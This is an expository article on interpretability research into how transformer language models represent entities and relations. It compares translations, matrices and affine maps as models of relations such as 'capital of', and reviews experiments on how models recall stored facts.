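# Relations as linear operators on entity representations in transformers

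## Features, relations and what a list of features leaves out

A fact such as "Paris is the capital of France" consists of a subject, a relation and an object, written (France, capital, Paris). A language model that completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris" has to get from an internal representation of France to one of Paris. One proposal from interpretability research, which studies how neural networks compute their outputs, is that models handle some relations as linear operators, so that multiplying the subject's representation by a matrix and adding a constant vector can approximate much of this step.

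The proposal matters because the usual account describes a transformer's representation of France as a list of properties, and such a list has no obvious place for a relation.

### From "The capital of France is" to "Paris"

Nearly all large language models are transformers, a type of neural network. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each one. If "The capital of France is" is split into five tokens, it becomes five vectors. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. The 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, an open model from Meta, has 32 layers, and each vector has 4,096 entries. Each layer reads the current vectors, computes an update to each one and adds it, so every position carries a running total. These running totals are called the residual stream. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language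 Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the whole architecture in these terms.

Two kinds of component compute the updates. An attention head moves information between positions. At position $i$ it assigns a weight $a_{ij}$ to its own position and to each earlier position $j$, with the weights summing to one, and adds

$$\sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, W_{OV}\, x_j$$

to the stream. Here $x_j$ is the vector at position $j$, and $W_{OV}$ is a matrix that belongs to the head and stays the same for every input. A head at "is" could put most of its weight on "France" and bring over part of what that position holds. Heads cannot look forward, though. The "France" position has access to "The capital of" but not to "is". Only the last position has access to the whole prompt, and the prediction of the next token comes from there.

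The other component is the MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer, which works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector $x$ by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function $g$ to each entry of the result, and multiplies by a second matrix, which gives $W_{\text{out}}\, g(W_{\text{in}}\, x)$. Ferrando and colleagues describe a common interpretation of the layer as a lookup table, in which each row of the first matrix detects a pattern in $x$ and each detected pattern adds the matching column of the second matrix to the stream.

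After the last layer, a matrix called the unembedding turns the vector at the last position into one score for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function converts these scores into probabilities. The token with the highest score, such as "Paris", is the model's top prediction.

A transformer's components add their outputs together, but the components themselves are nonlinear. The attention weights depend on the vectors they act on, the MLP layers apply a nonlinear function, and each component rescales its input before using it. So the architecture doesn't guarantee that the full computation from France to Paris is equivalent to multiplying by a matrix.

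Most work on that path starts from the subject representation $s$, the residual stream vector at a stated layer and at the last token of the subject's name. The last token is the natural choice because a name can span several tokens, and the model has access to the full name only at the last one, such as "Zealand" in "New Zealand".

### Features as directions

Taken one at a time, the 4,096 numbers in $s$ usually mean little to a human reader. The standard way to make sense of them is to look for features. A feature is a direction in the model's representation space that signals that some property is present. For France these might be directions for "country", "in Europe" and "French-speaking" (an illustration, not a measured list). The linear representation hypothesis says that models encode information as sums of such directions:

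$$x = \sum_{i=1}^{m} a_i v_i$$

where $v_i$ is the unit vector for feature $i$ and $a_i$ is its strength, which is zero for most features at any given moment. If the directions are nearly at right angles to one another, the inner product of $x$ with $v_i$ roughly recovers $a_i$. High-dimensional spaces have room for far more nearly perpendicular directions than dimensions, so a model can hold more features than its vectors have entries. Researchers call this superposition.

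The idea goes back to word vectors in which "king" minus "queen" was close to "man" minus "woman". Researchers disagree about how far it generalizes. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) reports that the GloVe word vectors got 75% on one test of such analogies and under 30% on a larger one. The survey separates a strong version of the hypothesis (all features are directions) from a weak one (some are). The strong version looks false because of counterexamples such as the days of the week, which several models place on a circle. The weak version is very hard to refute, since any counterexample can count as a feature it doesn't cover.

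The survey's remedy is to tie each claim to a particular model, layer, feature and dataset. One of its examples shows why the choice of feature matters. A small transformer trained on move sequences from the board game Othello seemed to encode the board badly when researchers used a linear readout to classify squares as black or white (62–75% accuracy). The same kind of readout reached 99% when it classified squares as "mine" or "yours". The survey also distinguishes the claim that an observer can read a property off the vector with a linear map from the claim that the model's later computation uses that property. Only an intervention, in which researchers change the vector and observe the output, can establish the second claim.

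Nobody could name millions of features by hand, so the field relies on sparse autoencoders to find them. A sparse autoencoder is a small separate network trained to rebuild a model's vectors out of a few active parts. Its encoder computes a strength for each candidate feature, $f_i(x) = \text{ReLU}(w_i \cdot x + c_i)$, where ReLU sets negative values to zero. Its decoder adds the features back up, $\hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$, and training minimizes

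$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\,\|d_i\|.$$

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The second penalizes every active feature, which pushes most strengths to zero. The result for each token is a feature list, which contains only the active features and their strengths.

The best-known demonstration is *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), in which Templeton, Conerly and colleagues trained three sparse autoencoders on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic. The largest had about 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the model's vectors, leaving up to 35% unexplained. One feature responds to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge, in text and in images, and turning it up makes the model more likely to write about the bridge. However, about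 65% of the features in the largest autoencoder never fired on a sample of ten million tokens, and the researchers call their collection incomplete.

### The dog and the man

Even a complete and correctly labelled list of features can leave out who did what to whom. "The dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" both involve a dog, a man and biting. If the representation of each sentence is the sum of those three feature vectors, the two representations are identical, because addition ignores order.

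Wattenberg and Viégas (2024) make this their main criticism in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, using a duck on a capybara as their example instead of the dog and the man. They argue that the success of feature discovery is incomplete without an account of how (or whether) networks combine features to represent relationships. They note that most computer programs use data structures much more complex than sets, and that programs that treat memory as just a collection of bytes are notoriously hard to read. The philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn had already argued in 1988 that neural networks are intrinsically limited in expressing such structured relations, and researchers have been proposing ways around their argument ever since.

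A transformer keeps a separate vector for each token, so the word order is still there. But a list of features for the "dog" position and another for the "man" position are not enough by themselves to determine how the two are related. The model has to use that information at the last position if the next sentence is to correctly state which of them went to hospital.

Another reply is that the model could have separate features for "dog that bites" and "dog that gets bitten", so the lists would differ. But the catalogue would then have two entries for dog, with no record that they concern the same concept. Wattenberg and Viégas call such duplicates echo features, and warn that an echo that is good for detecting a concept may be the wrong one to adjust for changing the model's behaviour. They also describe the opposite failure, "dark matter", where a model stores relational information in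 a form that feature-finding methods miss altogether. Both ideas are conjectures about idealized cases, as Wattenberg and Viégas acknowledge, but the point about addition needs no experiment.

A more technical response is to let features multiply as well as add. *PolySAE* (Koromilas, Demou and colleagues, 2026) points out that an additive decoder cannot distinguish "Starbucks" from a text that happens to mention a star and some coffee. Its autoencoder adds terms for pairs and triples of active features. Classifiers trained on its features scored about 8% better on average across four language models, with reconstruction about as good as before. The added terms help with compounds, but they don't obviously help distinguish "dog bites man" from "man bites dog", since the product of the "dog" and "man" strengths is the same in both.

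Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?*, ran a test close to the example of the dog and the man. They compared sentences such as "the lawyer saved the author" with a passive version that keeps the meaning ("the author was saved by the lawyer") and a reversed version that keeps the grammar ("the author saved the lawyer"). In all four models they tried, the vector for the original sentence was closer to that of the reversed version than to that of the passive. Human raters judged the original to be more similar to the passive.

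Overall similarity is a crude measure, since a small component of the vector could still carry the roles. So the team also trained a linear classifier to find role information in any subset of a layer's units, and found little. This second result is probably weaker evidence than it seems. The classifier mainly used the difference between two sentence vectors to judge whether their roles matched. If one direction carries the role, positive when the man is the agent and negative when the woman is, then matching pairs differ by about zero along that direction, and reversed pairs by a large positive or negative amount. No linear boundary puts zero on one side and both extremes on the other. Some attention heads in BERT, one of the four models, did capture the roles. The models are small and old by current standards, so the safest reading is that the roles are available somewhere but have little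 weight in the overall vector.

Feature lists can also fail when order doesn't matter. A yellow shovel is still a shovel, so adding "yellow" ought to add features and remove none. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) tested this in *Beyond a Bag of Features* with 200 nouns and up to five adjectives each. Typically, between 20% and 60% of the features active on the bare noun were inactive on the same noun when adjectives preceded it. It is unclear how much of this loss comes from the model and how much from the autoencoder. In the middle layers, about 60% of the lost features had been active at an earlier stage, so some of the loss may come from looking at one layer at a time. But wide enough autoencoders behaved as expected on artificial data made by summing known features, which suggests that real activations are not such simple sums.

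### Stored facts and relations in the text

The word "relation" covers two problems here. The first is how a model retrieves a stored fact about one entity. To complete "The capital of France is", the model has to supply "Paris", which isn't in the text, from what its weights stored during training. The second is how a model represents a relation between two entities in the current text. Stored knowledge about dogs doesn't determine who bit whom in "the dog bit the man", so the model has to work that out from the sentence. Keeping track of which entity fills which role, or has which attribute, is called binding.

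A single prompt can require both. To complete "Marie lives in France and Tomás lives in Peru. The capital of the country where Marie lives is", a model must first bind Marie to France using the text and then retrieve Paris from its weights. An explanation of the second step could be correct without explaining the first. The complaint about feature lists is strongest for binding, but most of the experiments on relations as operators concern stored facts.

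If a feature is a vector, a relation might be a map between vectors. "Capital of" would then be an operator that takes the vector for France to a vector for Paris, and the vector for Japan to one for Tokyo, rather than another entry in the list for France alongside "country" and "in Europe". Such a map has a direction, since it goes from country to capital and not back, and a sum of features lacks this. Wattenberg and Viégas include the idea among their candidates and trace it to work by Alberto Paccanaro and Geoffrey Hinton in 2001. According to the survey by Lee and colleagues, a map of this kind in current language models fits countries and their capitals well but fails for companies and their CEOs, even though the models have learned both relations.

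## Translations, matrices and affine maps: what each can express

With $s$ as the subject's vector, researchers have mostly used three forms of map for a relation:

$$\text{translation: } s + b \qquad\quad \text{matrix: } Ws \qquad\quad \text{affine map: } Ws + b$$

The vector $b$ and the matrix $W$ belong to the relation and stay the same for every subject. Translations and plain matrices are special cases of affine maps. An affine map is a translation when $W$ is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged, and a plain matrix when $b$ is zero. With vectors of 4,096 entries, a translation has 4,096 parameters and a matrix has about 16.8 million.

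### Relations as learned matrices

Paccanaro and Hinton (2000) proposed the matrix form in *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts using Linear Relational Embedding*. Their data were triplets such as (Colin, aunt, Jennifer), in which the names began as arbitrary symbols. They gave each person a vector and each relation a matrix, and trained them all together until multiplying the subject's vector by the relation's matrix produced a vector closer to the right object's vector than to any other. In a language model, by contrast, training on text has already fixed the subject vectors, so researchers can only look for a map that fits them.

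The obvious training objective is to minimize the squared distance between $Ws$ and the object's vector $o$. It fails, because the system can reach zero error by shrinking every vector to zero. So Paccanaro and Hinton treated $Ws$ as a noisy copy of one of the known vectors, and maximized the log probability that it was a copy of the right one:

$$G = \sum_{c} \frac{1}{K_c} \log \frac{e^{-\|W_c s_c - o_c\|^2}}{\sum_i e^{-\|W_c s_c - v_i\|^2}}$$

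The outer sum runs over the triplets, and the $v_i$ are the vectors of all known concepts. The denominator pushes the product away from wrong answers, which prevents the collapse. $K_c$, the number of correct answers to the question (two for Colin's aunts), keeps questions with many answers from dominating.

Arithmetic modulo 10 shows most clearly what a matrix can do here. If the numbers 0 to 9 are 36 degrees apart on a circle, each operation can be a rotation. Adding 3 rotates the vector for 4 by 108 degrees, from 144 to 252 degrees, which is the position of 7. After training on 70 of the 90 possible triplets, the system found an equivalent solution in two dimensions and completed all 90 correctly. It ordered the numbers differently around the circle, so adding 1 was a rotation of about −108 degrees. Adding 3 was therefore a rotation of about −324 degrees, which is the same as 36 degrees.

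The harder test used two family trees, one English and one Italian, with 24 people, 12 relations and 112 triplets. Three dimensions were enough to get every triplet right, including 12 that the researchers had left out of training. The system found both of Colin's aunts when neither fact was in the training data. Hinton's 1986 neural network for the same problem typically made one or two errors with only four triplets left out. The two trees have the same shape, though, so a missing English fact could have an Italian counterpart in the training data. A real family tree with 49 people and 644 triplets lacked this advantage, and errors rose slowly as more triplets were left out.

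In most of its errors on the real tree, the system treated "brother of" as "son of the parents of", which makes every man his own brother. Paccanaro and Hinton attribute this to the lack of any mechanism for variable binding. But a matrix can exclude the man himself, at least when the people's vectors are linearly independent. If $M$ maps a man to the sum of himself and his brothers, then $M$ minus the identity matrix maps him to the sum of his brothers alone. In the later *Learning hierarchical structures with Linear Relational Embedding*, Paccanaro and Hinton concede that nothing in the data specified that a man cannot be his own brother.

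That later paper also applied matrices to word order. It built a sentence's vector from pairs, multiplying the left member of each pair by one matrix and the right member by another, then adding the results. With $C_1$ for the first position and $C_2$ for the second, "dog" before "man" gives $C_1 d + C_2 m$, and "man" before "dog" gives $C_1 m + C_2 d$. These sums are generally different, whereas adding $d$ and $m$ without the matrices gives the same vector in either order. Trained on simple four-word sentences with a vocabulary of 14 words, the system could generate every sentence that obeyed the rules behind its training data, and no others. Matrices can therefore mark a word's role in a sentence as well as store facts. Sutskever and Hinton's *Using matrices to model symbolic relationships* later made the objects matrices too, which made it possible to represent relations between relations.

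### Offsets between word vectors

Translations became popular through word vectors. Mikolov, Yih and Zweig (2013), in *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations*, took vectors from a neural network that had learned to predict the next word, and found that pairs of words in the same relation differed by roughly the same vector. To answer "man is to king as woman is to what?", they computed

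$$y = x_{\text{king}} - x_{\text{man}} + x_{\text{woman}}$$

and chose the word whose vector had the highest cosine similarity to $y$. The difference between "king" and "man" acts as $b$. On 8,000 questions about grammar ("see" is to "saw" as "return" is to what?), the best vectors got almost 40% right, while guessing would get a small fraction of a percent.

The accuracy overstates how consistent the offsets are, because most studies exclude the three words in the question as possible answers. When Linzen (2016) allowed them in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, the nearest word to $y$ was the starting word ("woman" in this example) in 93% of cases. For plurals, choosing the starting word's nearest neighbour, with no offset, was right 70% of the time. *Analogies minus analogy test* (2020) attributes the problem to offsets that vary too much between pairs to bring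 $y$ closer to the correct answer than to the starting word.

Success also depends heavily on the relation. *Analogy-based Detection of Morphological and Semantic Relations With Word Embeddings* (Gladkova, Drozd and Matsuoka, 2016) covers 40 relations with 99,200 questions. Countries and capitals were among the best relations. One model scored 69–79% on them, depending on its settings, but 0% on animals and their shelters (fox, den). An older standard test overstated how well the method works in general, because more than half of its semantic questions were about capitals.

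Both forms also appear in work on knowledge graphs, which are databases of triplets such as (Rome, is capital of, Italy). Many models of these graphs learn a vector for each entity and a function for each relation. The function may add a vector, multiply by a matrix or do both. *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models* (Hernandez et al., 2023) cites surveys that list more than 40 techniques. Hernandez and colleagues looked for the affine form inside language models that had not been trained to use it.

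### Three countries and their capitals

A small example shows what each form can and can't do. Let $e_1, e_2, e_3$ stand for France, Spain and Japan, and let $f_1, f_2, f_3$ stand for Paris, Madrid and Tokyo, where all six are mutually orthogonal unit vectors. A linear readout, like the unembedding in a transformer, scores each word by the inner product of its vector with the map's output.

Suppose a translation is to handle "capital of". The score of capital $j$ for country $i$ is

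$$f_j \cdot (e_i + b) = f_j \cdot e_i + f_j \cdot b = f_j \cdot b,$$

because $f_j \cdot e_i$ is zero. The country has dropped out. Whatever $b$ is, the three capitals get the same scores for France as for Japan, so the translation can be right about at most one country (or leave a tie). The natural choice for $b$ is the average offset from country to capital, $\tfrac{1}{3}(f_1+f_2+f_3-e_1-e_2-e_3)$. Starting from France, it gives every capital a score of 1/3 and France itself 2/3, so the top answer is the starting word, as it usually was in Linzen's test.

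A translation can select the right capital if the country's vector already points towards it. Let France be $e_1 + 0.3 f_1 + 0.3 l_1$, where $l_1$ is another orthogonal unit vector, for the word "French", and let $b = 2(f_1 + f_2 + f_3)$. Paris now has the highest score, 2.3, while Madrid and Tokyo score 2, France scores 1.78 and French scores 0.3. A different $b$, pointing towards languages, would give French the highest score instead. So a translation can select the kind of answer (a capital, a language), but the vector for France must already contain the link to Paris. The same is true of any linear readout and any vectors, because a translation adds $u_t \cdot b$ to the score of word $t$, where $u_t$ is the word's readout vector, and this amount doesn't depend on the subject.

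It also explains why "king" and "queen" make such a good example. If "woman" is a vector $w$ and "queen" is $r + w$, where $r$ represents royalty, then adding $r$ to "woman" gives "queen" exactly. The name "Paris" does not contain "France" in the way that the vector for "queen" contains the vector for "woman".

A matrix doesn't need the head start. Take

$$W = f_1 e_1^\top + f_2 e_2^\top + f_3 e_3^\top.$$

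Each term is a column times a row, which makes a matrix. Applied to a vector $x$, the term $f_1 e_1^\top$ computes the inner product $e_1 \cdot x$, a single number, and returns that multiple of $f_1$. In other words, it reads one direction and writes another. For France,

$$W e_1 = f_1 (e_1 \cdot e_1) + f_2 (e_2 \cdot e_1) + f_3 (e_3 \cdot e_1) = f_1,$$

and likewise $We_2 = f_2$ and $We_3 = f_3$. All three capitals come out right, although no country's vector has any component along its capital. *Experimental Support for a Categorical Compositional Distributional Model of Meaning* (2011) describes a similar recipe for relational words such as verbs, in which the matrix for a word is a sum of contributions from the words that occur with it in text.

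Every matrix is a sum of read-write pairs. The singular value decomposition writes it as $\sum_k \sigma_k\, p_k q_k^\top$, where the read directions $q_k$ are orthogonal to one another, the write directions $p_k$ are too, and the strength $\sigma_k$ says how much each pair matters. The number of pairs with nonzero strength is the rank of the matrix. It is tempting to interpret each pair as a fact, but the choice of pairs isn't always unique. With $e_\pm = (e_1 \pm e_2)/\sqrt{2}$ and $f_\pm = (f_1 \pm f_2)/\sqrt{2}$,

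$$f_1 e_1^\top + f_2 e_2^\top = f_+ e_+^\top + f_- e_-^\top.$$

The two sides are the same matrix, although the left looks like one entry for France and one for Spain, while the right has an entry for what the two countries have in common and another for how they differ.

This $W$ is a lookup table with three entries. For a fourth country whose vector $e_4$ is orthogonal to the first three, it returns zero. A matrix can work for new countries only if their vectors share some structure with the old ones, as the numbers did in the rotation example. Fitting the known pairs is not evidence of such structure, because for any set of linearly independent vectors, some matrix maps them to any chosen outputs, even the wrong capitals. The vectors for 50 countries in a space of 4,096 dimensions could easily be independent. An informative test therefore needs subjects that were not used to estimate the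 matrix.

An affine map combines the two effects. The matrix favours Paris when the subject is France, and the constant favours capitals over every other kind of word for any subject. Sometimes a matrix alone can have the same effect as adding the constant. If every country's vector also contains a shared unit vector $t$ that means "country" and is orthogonal to the rest, the matrix $W + b t^\top$ maps $t$ to $b$, so it returns $f_i + b$ for every country $i$.

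The constant matters much more for some relations than for others. Xia and Kalita (2025), in *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models*, estimated both a matrix alone and an affine map for relations in GPT-J, an open language model. On relations between word forms, such as singular and plural, the matrix alone reproduced the model's top token 90% of the time and the affine map 95%. On other relations, including facts and word meanings, the figures were 40% and 61%.

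### Relations that are not one-to-one

Each country in the example has one capital, and each capital has one country. Continents are different, since France and Spain are both in Europe. Let $g_1$ and $g_2$ be unit vectors for Europe and Asia, orthogonal to each other and to the countries. The matrix for "continent of" is

$$W = g_1 (e_1 + e_2)^\top + g_2 e_3^\top.$$

$W$ handles all three countries with two read-write pairs instead of three, so its rank is 2. But $W(e_1 - e_2) = 0$, so the output loses the difference between France and Spain, and no inverse can recover it. The usual substitute, the pseudoinverse, sends Europe to $(e_1 + e_2)/2$, halfway between the two countries. The capital matrix can be inverted on these vectors, since its transpose sends each capital back to its country.

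A translation that mapped both France and Spain to exactly Europe would need $e_1 + b = e_2 + b$, so the two countries would have to be the same vector. An approximate readout loosens this requirement but doesn't remove the difficulty. Linzen found that offsets answered questions from US cities to their states with 69% accuracy and questions from states to cities with 17%. He suggests that offsets are unlikely to be the same for different cities when many cities map to one state. That can't fully explain the drop, because accuracy on well-known capitals, where the pairs are one-to-one, also fell from 90% to 53% when he reversed the questions. The target word's neighbourhood in the vector space also matters, since the effect of reversal on the offset method correlated at 0.72 across relations with its effect on the nearest-neighbour baseline.

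Translations do worse on symmetric relations such as "spouse of". If $s + b = o$ and $o + b = s$, then $2b = 0$, so $b$ is zero and the two spouses have the same vector. The same argument applies to any relation that returns to its starting point when repeated. For example, adding 1 ten times modulo 10 gives back the original number, so an exact translation would need $10b = 0$, whereas a rotation can represent this relation exactly.

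For a matrix $W$ to represent a symmetric relation, applying it twice must return the original vector, so $W^2 s = s$. If orthogonal unit vectors $a_1$ and $a_2$ represent two spouses, $W = a_2 a_1^\top + a_1 a_2^\top$ swaps them. It preserves their sum, which represents what the couple share, and reverses the sign of their difference, which represents what distinguishes them. This requires enough dimensions to keep the spouses' vectors distinct. When Paccanaro and Hinton embedded the family trees in only two dimensions, both spouses in several couples ended up with the same vector, so each of these people came out as their own spouse.

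Each of the three forms returns exactly one vector, so no choice of $W$ or $b$ can return several objects for one subject. For example, Colin has two aunts, Jennifer and Margaret. Paccanaro and Hinton point out in their paper on hierarchical structures that a matrix's output can equal both aunts' vectors only if those vectors are the same. The output can still be close to both. In the three-dimensional family tree, the output for Colin's aunt was 1.61 from Jennifer and 1.65 from Margaret, and the next nearest person was 3.06 away.

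The right answers come first in such a ranking, but the output doesn't indicate where they end. If a relation's output is $j + 0.6m$, where $j$ and $m$ are orthogonal unit vectors for Jennifer and Margaret, Margaret could be a second aunt or just somebody who resembles one. In *Extracting Distributed Representations of Concepts and Relations from Positive and Negative Propositions*, Paccanaro and Hinton addressed this by giving each relation a learned radius. Every known person within that distance of the output counts as an answer, and if there is nobody there, the answer is "don't know". With five dimensions, the system correctly gave Charlotte exactly two uncles, even though one of those answers was missing from its training data. The cut-off is a nonlinear step applied after the matrix.

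## How a transformer looks up a fact about an entity

A transformer uses the same attention heads and MLP layers to process every relation. No component is a matrix for "capital of", even though an affine map can send the representation of France to that of Paris. Researchers have disabled or replaced parts of the computation and measured how the prediction changes, and from this they have worked out roughly what these components do with a factual prompt.

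This work produced the following account of how a transformer completes "The capital of France is". Early and middle MLP layers add known attributes to the vector at "France", perhaps including Paris, French and the euro. Researchers call this enrichment. Information about the relation moves from "capital of" to the final position, "is". In later layers, attention heads at "is" use that information to retrieve Paris from the position of "France".

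### Restoring one vector at a time

The evidence for enrichment began with Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They ran GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer model from OpenAI, three times on prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". On a normal run, they recorded the residual stream at every position and layer. On a corrupted run, they added random noise to the initial vectors of the subject's tokens, which often cost the model the right answer ("Seattle"). On the last run they added the same noise but set a single vector back to its normal value. The indirect effect of that vector is the probability it recovers for the right object $o$:

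$$\text{IE} = P_{\text{restored}}(o) - P_{\text{corrupted}}(o)$$

Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the vector at the subject's last token in layer 15 recovered 8.7 points, a little under half the loss. Restoring vectors just before the prediction also had large effects, as expected, but the effect at the subject's last token was a new finding. Restoring MLP outputs at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6.

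To test the role of the MLP layers, Meng and colleagues restored a clean vector at the subject's last token while freezing the MLP outputs at that position in their corrupted state. Restoring the vector at the lowest layers then had almost no effect, but restoring it at higher layers still worked. Freezing the attention outputs instead did not cause this change. So a clean vector in the lowest layers helps mainly because later MLP layers process it. They proposed that middle MLP layers recall facts about the subject and that attention copies the result to the end of the prompt.

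They also tested the idea by editing a fact. An MLP layer's second matrix multiplies a vector of activations $k$, which depends on the subject, and returns an output $v$. To make the model place the Space Needle in Paris, they replaced the matrix $W$ with

$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k)^\top,$$

where $C$ summarizes typical activations, to limit the damage to other facts, and $\Lambda$ is the vector that makes $\hat{W}k$ equal the desired new output. In the terms of the three-country example, the edit adds one read-write pair. On a test of 10,000 facts, it raised the share of desired answers from 22% to 99.8%. The success of an edit is weak evidence about where the model had stored the old fact, though. Peter Hase and others showed in 2023 that editing weights elsewhere in the network can also change a fact.

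### Cutting the path to the prediction

Restoration shows which vectors carry useful information, but not the route that information takes. In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) studied the route by blocking attention between chosen positions. They tested GPT-2 XL and the 28-layer GPT-J, each on about 1,200 facts that it answered correctly. Blocking the last position from attending to the subject across several adjacent middle and upper layers cut the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking its attention to the other words cut the probability by 35–45%, with the effect appearing in earlier layers. Information about the relation therefore seems to reach the last position before information about the subject does.

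To measure enrichment, Geva and colleagues applied the unembedding to intermediate vectors, took the 50 highest-scoring tokens and counted how many appeared in Wikipedia passages about the subject (after removing common words). For "Iron Man", the top tokens in GPT-2 XL included "Marvel", "Ultron" and "Stark". About 4% of the top tokens were related to the subject when the unembedding was applied to the average of the subject's initial token vectors, compared with close to 50% at the subject's last token in the upper layers. Setting ten consecutive early MLP updates to zero reduced this rate by about 88%, while doing the same to attention updates reduced it by less than 30%. The unembedding gives only a rough reading of early layers, but the result agrees with the restoration experiment, which used a different method.

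To find where the model extracts the answer, the researchers checked whether the attention update at the last position, decoded by itself, had the model's final answer as its top token. This happened in at least one layer of GPT-2 XL for 68% of the facts, compared with 31% for the MLP updates. Blocking attention to the subject reduced the 68% to 30%. The answer's average rank at the subject's position was about 1,000, so the attention layers did more than copy whatever was most prominent there. Extraction also depended on enrichment, since the rate fell by up to half when the researchers gave later attention layers the subject's vectors from early layers, before enrichment was complete.

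In the remaining third of cases, no single layer's attention update ranked the answer first. The model still got these facts right, so the answer must have come from some combination of updates.

### What changes with the prompt and the model

When a prompt gives the relation before the subject, the relation could influence enrichment. In "The capital of France is", for example, the vector at "France" could encode Paris more strongly than other attributes of France. Researchers often describe enrichment as happening before the model has processed the relation, but this is true only when the relation comes after the subject, as in "France has the capital".

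The text before a subject can affect its representation, although *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues, 2026) summarizes earlier work as showing that enrichment depends largely on the subject's name and not on the preceding text. In *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall*, Niwa, Kaneko and Inui (2026) studied prompts like "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for", where the answer depends on the year. They replaced the vector at the subject's last token with the vector from the same prompt with a different year. In four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, this raised the score of the answer for the new year, lowered the score of the answer for the original year and barely changed the scores of answers for other years. A generic "2010" component, estimated from other subjects, reproduced at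 most about a quarter of the effect. The subject representation therefore depends on the prompt as well as the name, so a map estimated from one kind of prompt might not fit another.

The roles of MLP layers and attention also seem to vary between models. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, repeated the restoration experiment and found the familiar early MLP effects in GPT and Llama models. In a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model and a DeepSeek model, early attention layers at the subject's last token had the larger effect. The DeepSeek model is a further-trained Qwen model, so the two results are better treated as evidence about one architecture. The first check, which froze the attention outputs in their corrupted state, showed little difference, but setting the outputs to zero supported the result. Early attention might be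 doing something fairly simple in these models, such as joining the tokens of a long name, before the model retrieves any fact about the subject.

### One attention head as an operator

In this account, attention heads retrieve the answer. By the formula from the first section, head $h$ adds $\sum_{j \le N} a^h_{Nj} W^h_{OV} x_j$ at the last position $N$. The matrix $W^h_{OV}$ is the product $W^h_O W^h_V$, where the value matrix $W^h_V$ compresses each vector $x_j$ and the output matrix $W^h_O$ expands the result back to full size. In the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, the compressed vector has 128 entries, so $W^h_{OV}$ consists of at most 128 read-write pairs.

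One term in the sum comes from the subject's last token. If $a_h$ is the attention weight on that token, the term is

$$a_h\, W^h_{OV}\, s.$$

As long as $a_h$ stays fixed, this is exactly a matrix times the subject representation, with no approximation. But two things complicate it. The model normalizes $s$ before the head receives it. In Llama models, this means dividing $s$ by the root mean square of its entries, $r(s)$, and multiplying each entry by a learned constant. With those constants on the diagonal of a matrix $D$, the term becomes

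$$\frac{a_h}{r(s)}\, W^h_{OV} D\, s,$$

which is linear only if $r(s)$ is also treated as a constant. GPT-2's version subtracts the mean of the entries as well and adds a constant vector, which makes the term affine.

The attention weight is the other complication. Apart from adjustments for position,

$$a^h_{Nj} = \frac{e^{\,q \cdot k_j/\sqrt{m}}}{\sum_{i \le N} e^{\,q \cdot k_i/\sqrt{m}}}, \qquad q = W^h_Q x_N, \qquad k_j = W^h_K x_j,$$

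where $m$ is the number of entries in the compressed vector. The subject representation affects its own weight through $k_j$. Suppose there are only two positions, and the exponent is 1 for the subject and 0 for the other position. The subject's weight is then 0.73. Without normalization, doubling $s$ would raise the exponent to 2 and the weight to 0.88, so the subject's term would grow by a factor of 2.4. A linear map would give exactly 2. With normalization, doubling $s$ would change nothing, because $r(s)$ would double too.

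So the matrix determines what the head would move from the subject's position, and the attention weight scales it. The relation can't change a head's matrix, but it can influence the weight, because $q$ is computed from the last position, which already contains information about "capital of".

Some of these matrices resemble lookup tables. Geva and colleagues fed the initial vectors of the subject's tokens through each head's matrix and compared the output with the vocabulary. The answer was among the ten highest-scoring tokens for at least one head in 30% of the cases where attention extracted the answer in GPT-2 XL, and in 39% of such cases in GPT-J. In GPT-2 XL, these links between subject and answer were spread over 150 heads. The calculation probably misses some links, since the heads normally receive enriched vectors instead of initial ones.

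### Adding up partial answers

In *Summing Up The Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024) argue that models recall facts by adding several incomplete answers together, so a single head doesn't have to pick out the right answer. The model computes its final scores by multiplying the sum of its components' outputs by the unembedding matrix. Apart from the last normalization, each component therefore directly adds a separate number to a token's score. For an attention head, Chughtai et al. split this number into the part from the subject's tokens and the part from the relation's words.

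In Pythia-2.8b, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, this revealed several types of contribution. For subject heads, at least ten times as much of the contribution to the right answer comes from the subject as from the relation. These heads supply attributes of the subject, sometimes irrelevant ones, so on the prompt "Michael Jordan is from the country of", one head still promotes "basketball". Relation heads have the opposite ratio and promote many answers of the right kind, such as a range of countries, almost regardless of the subject. Mixed heads do both. The MLP layers at the last position mostly behave like relation heads, raising the scores of many countries without favouring the right one.

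Invented scores for "The capital of France is" show how this could work:

| | Paris | French | Madrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| From a subject head | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| From a relation head | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 5 | 3 | 2 |

Neither head alone scores Paris above every alternative, but Paris is the only token that both promote. *Understanding Contextual Recall in Transformers* (2026) constructs a one-layer model without MLP layers in which a subject head and a relation head jointly produce the right attribute in a similar way, so combining heads this way is sufficient, at least in a simplified setting.

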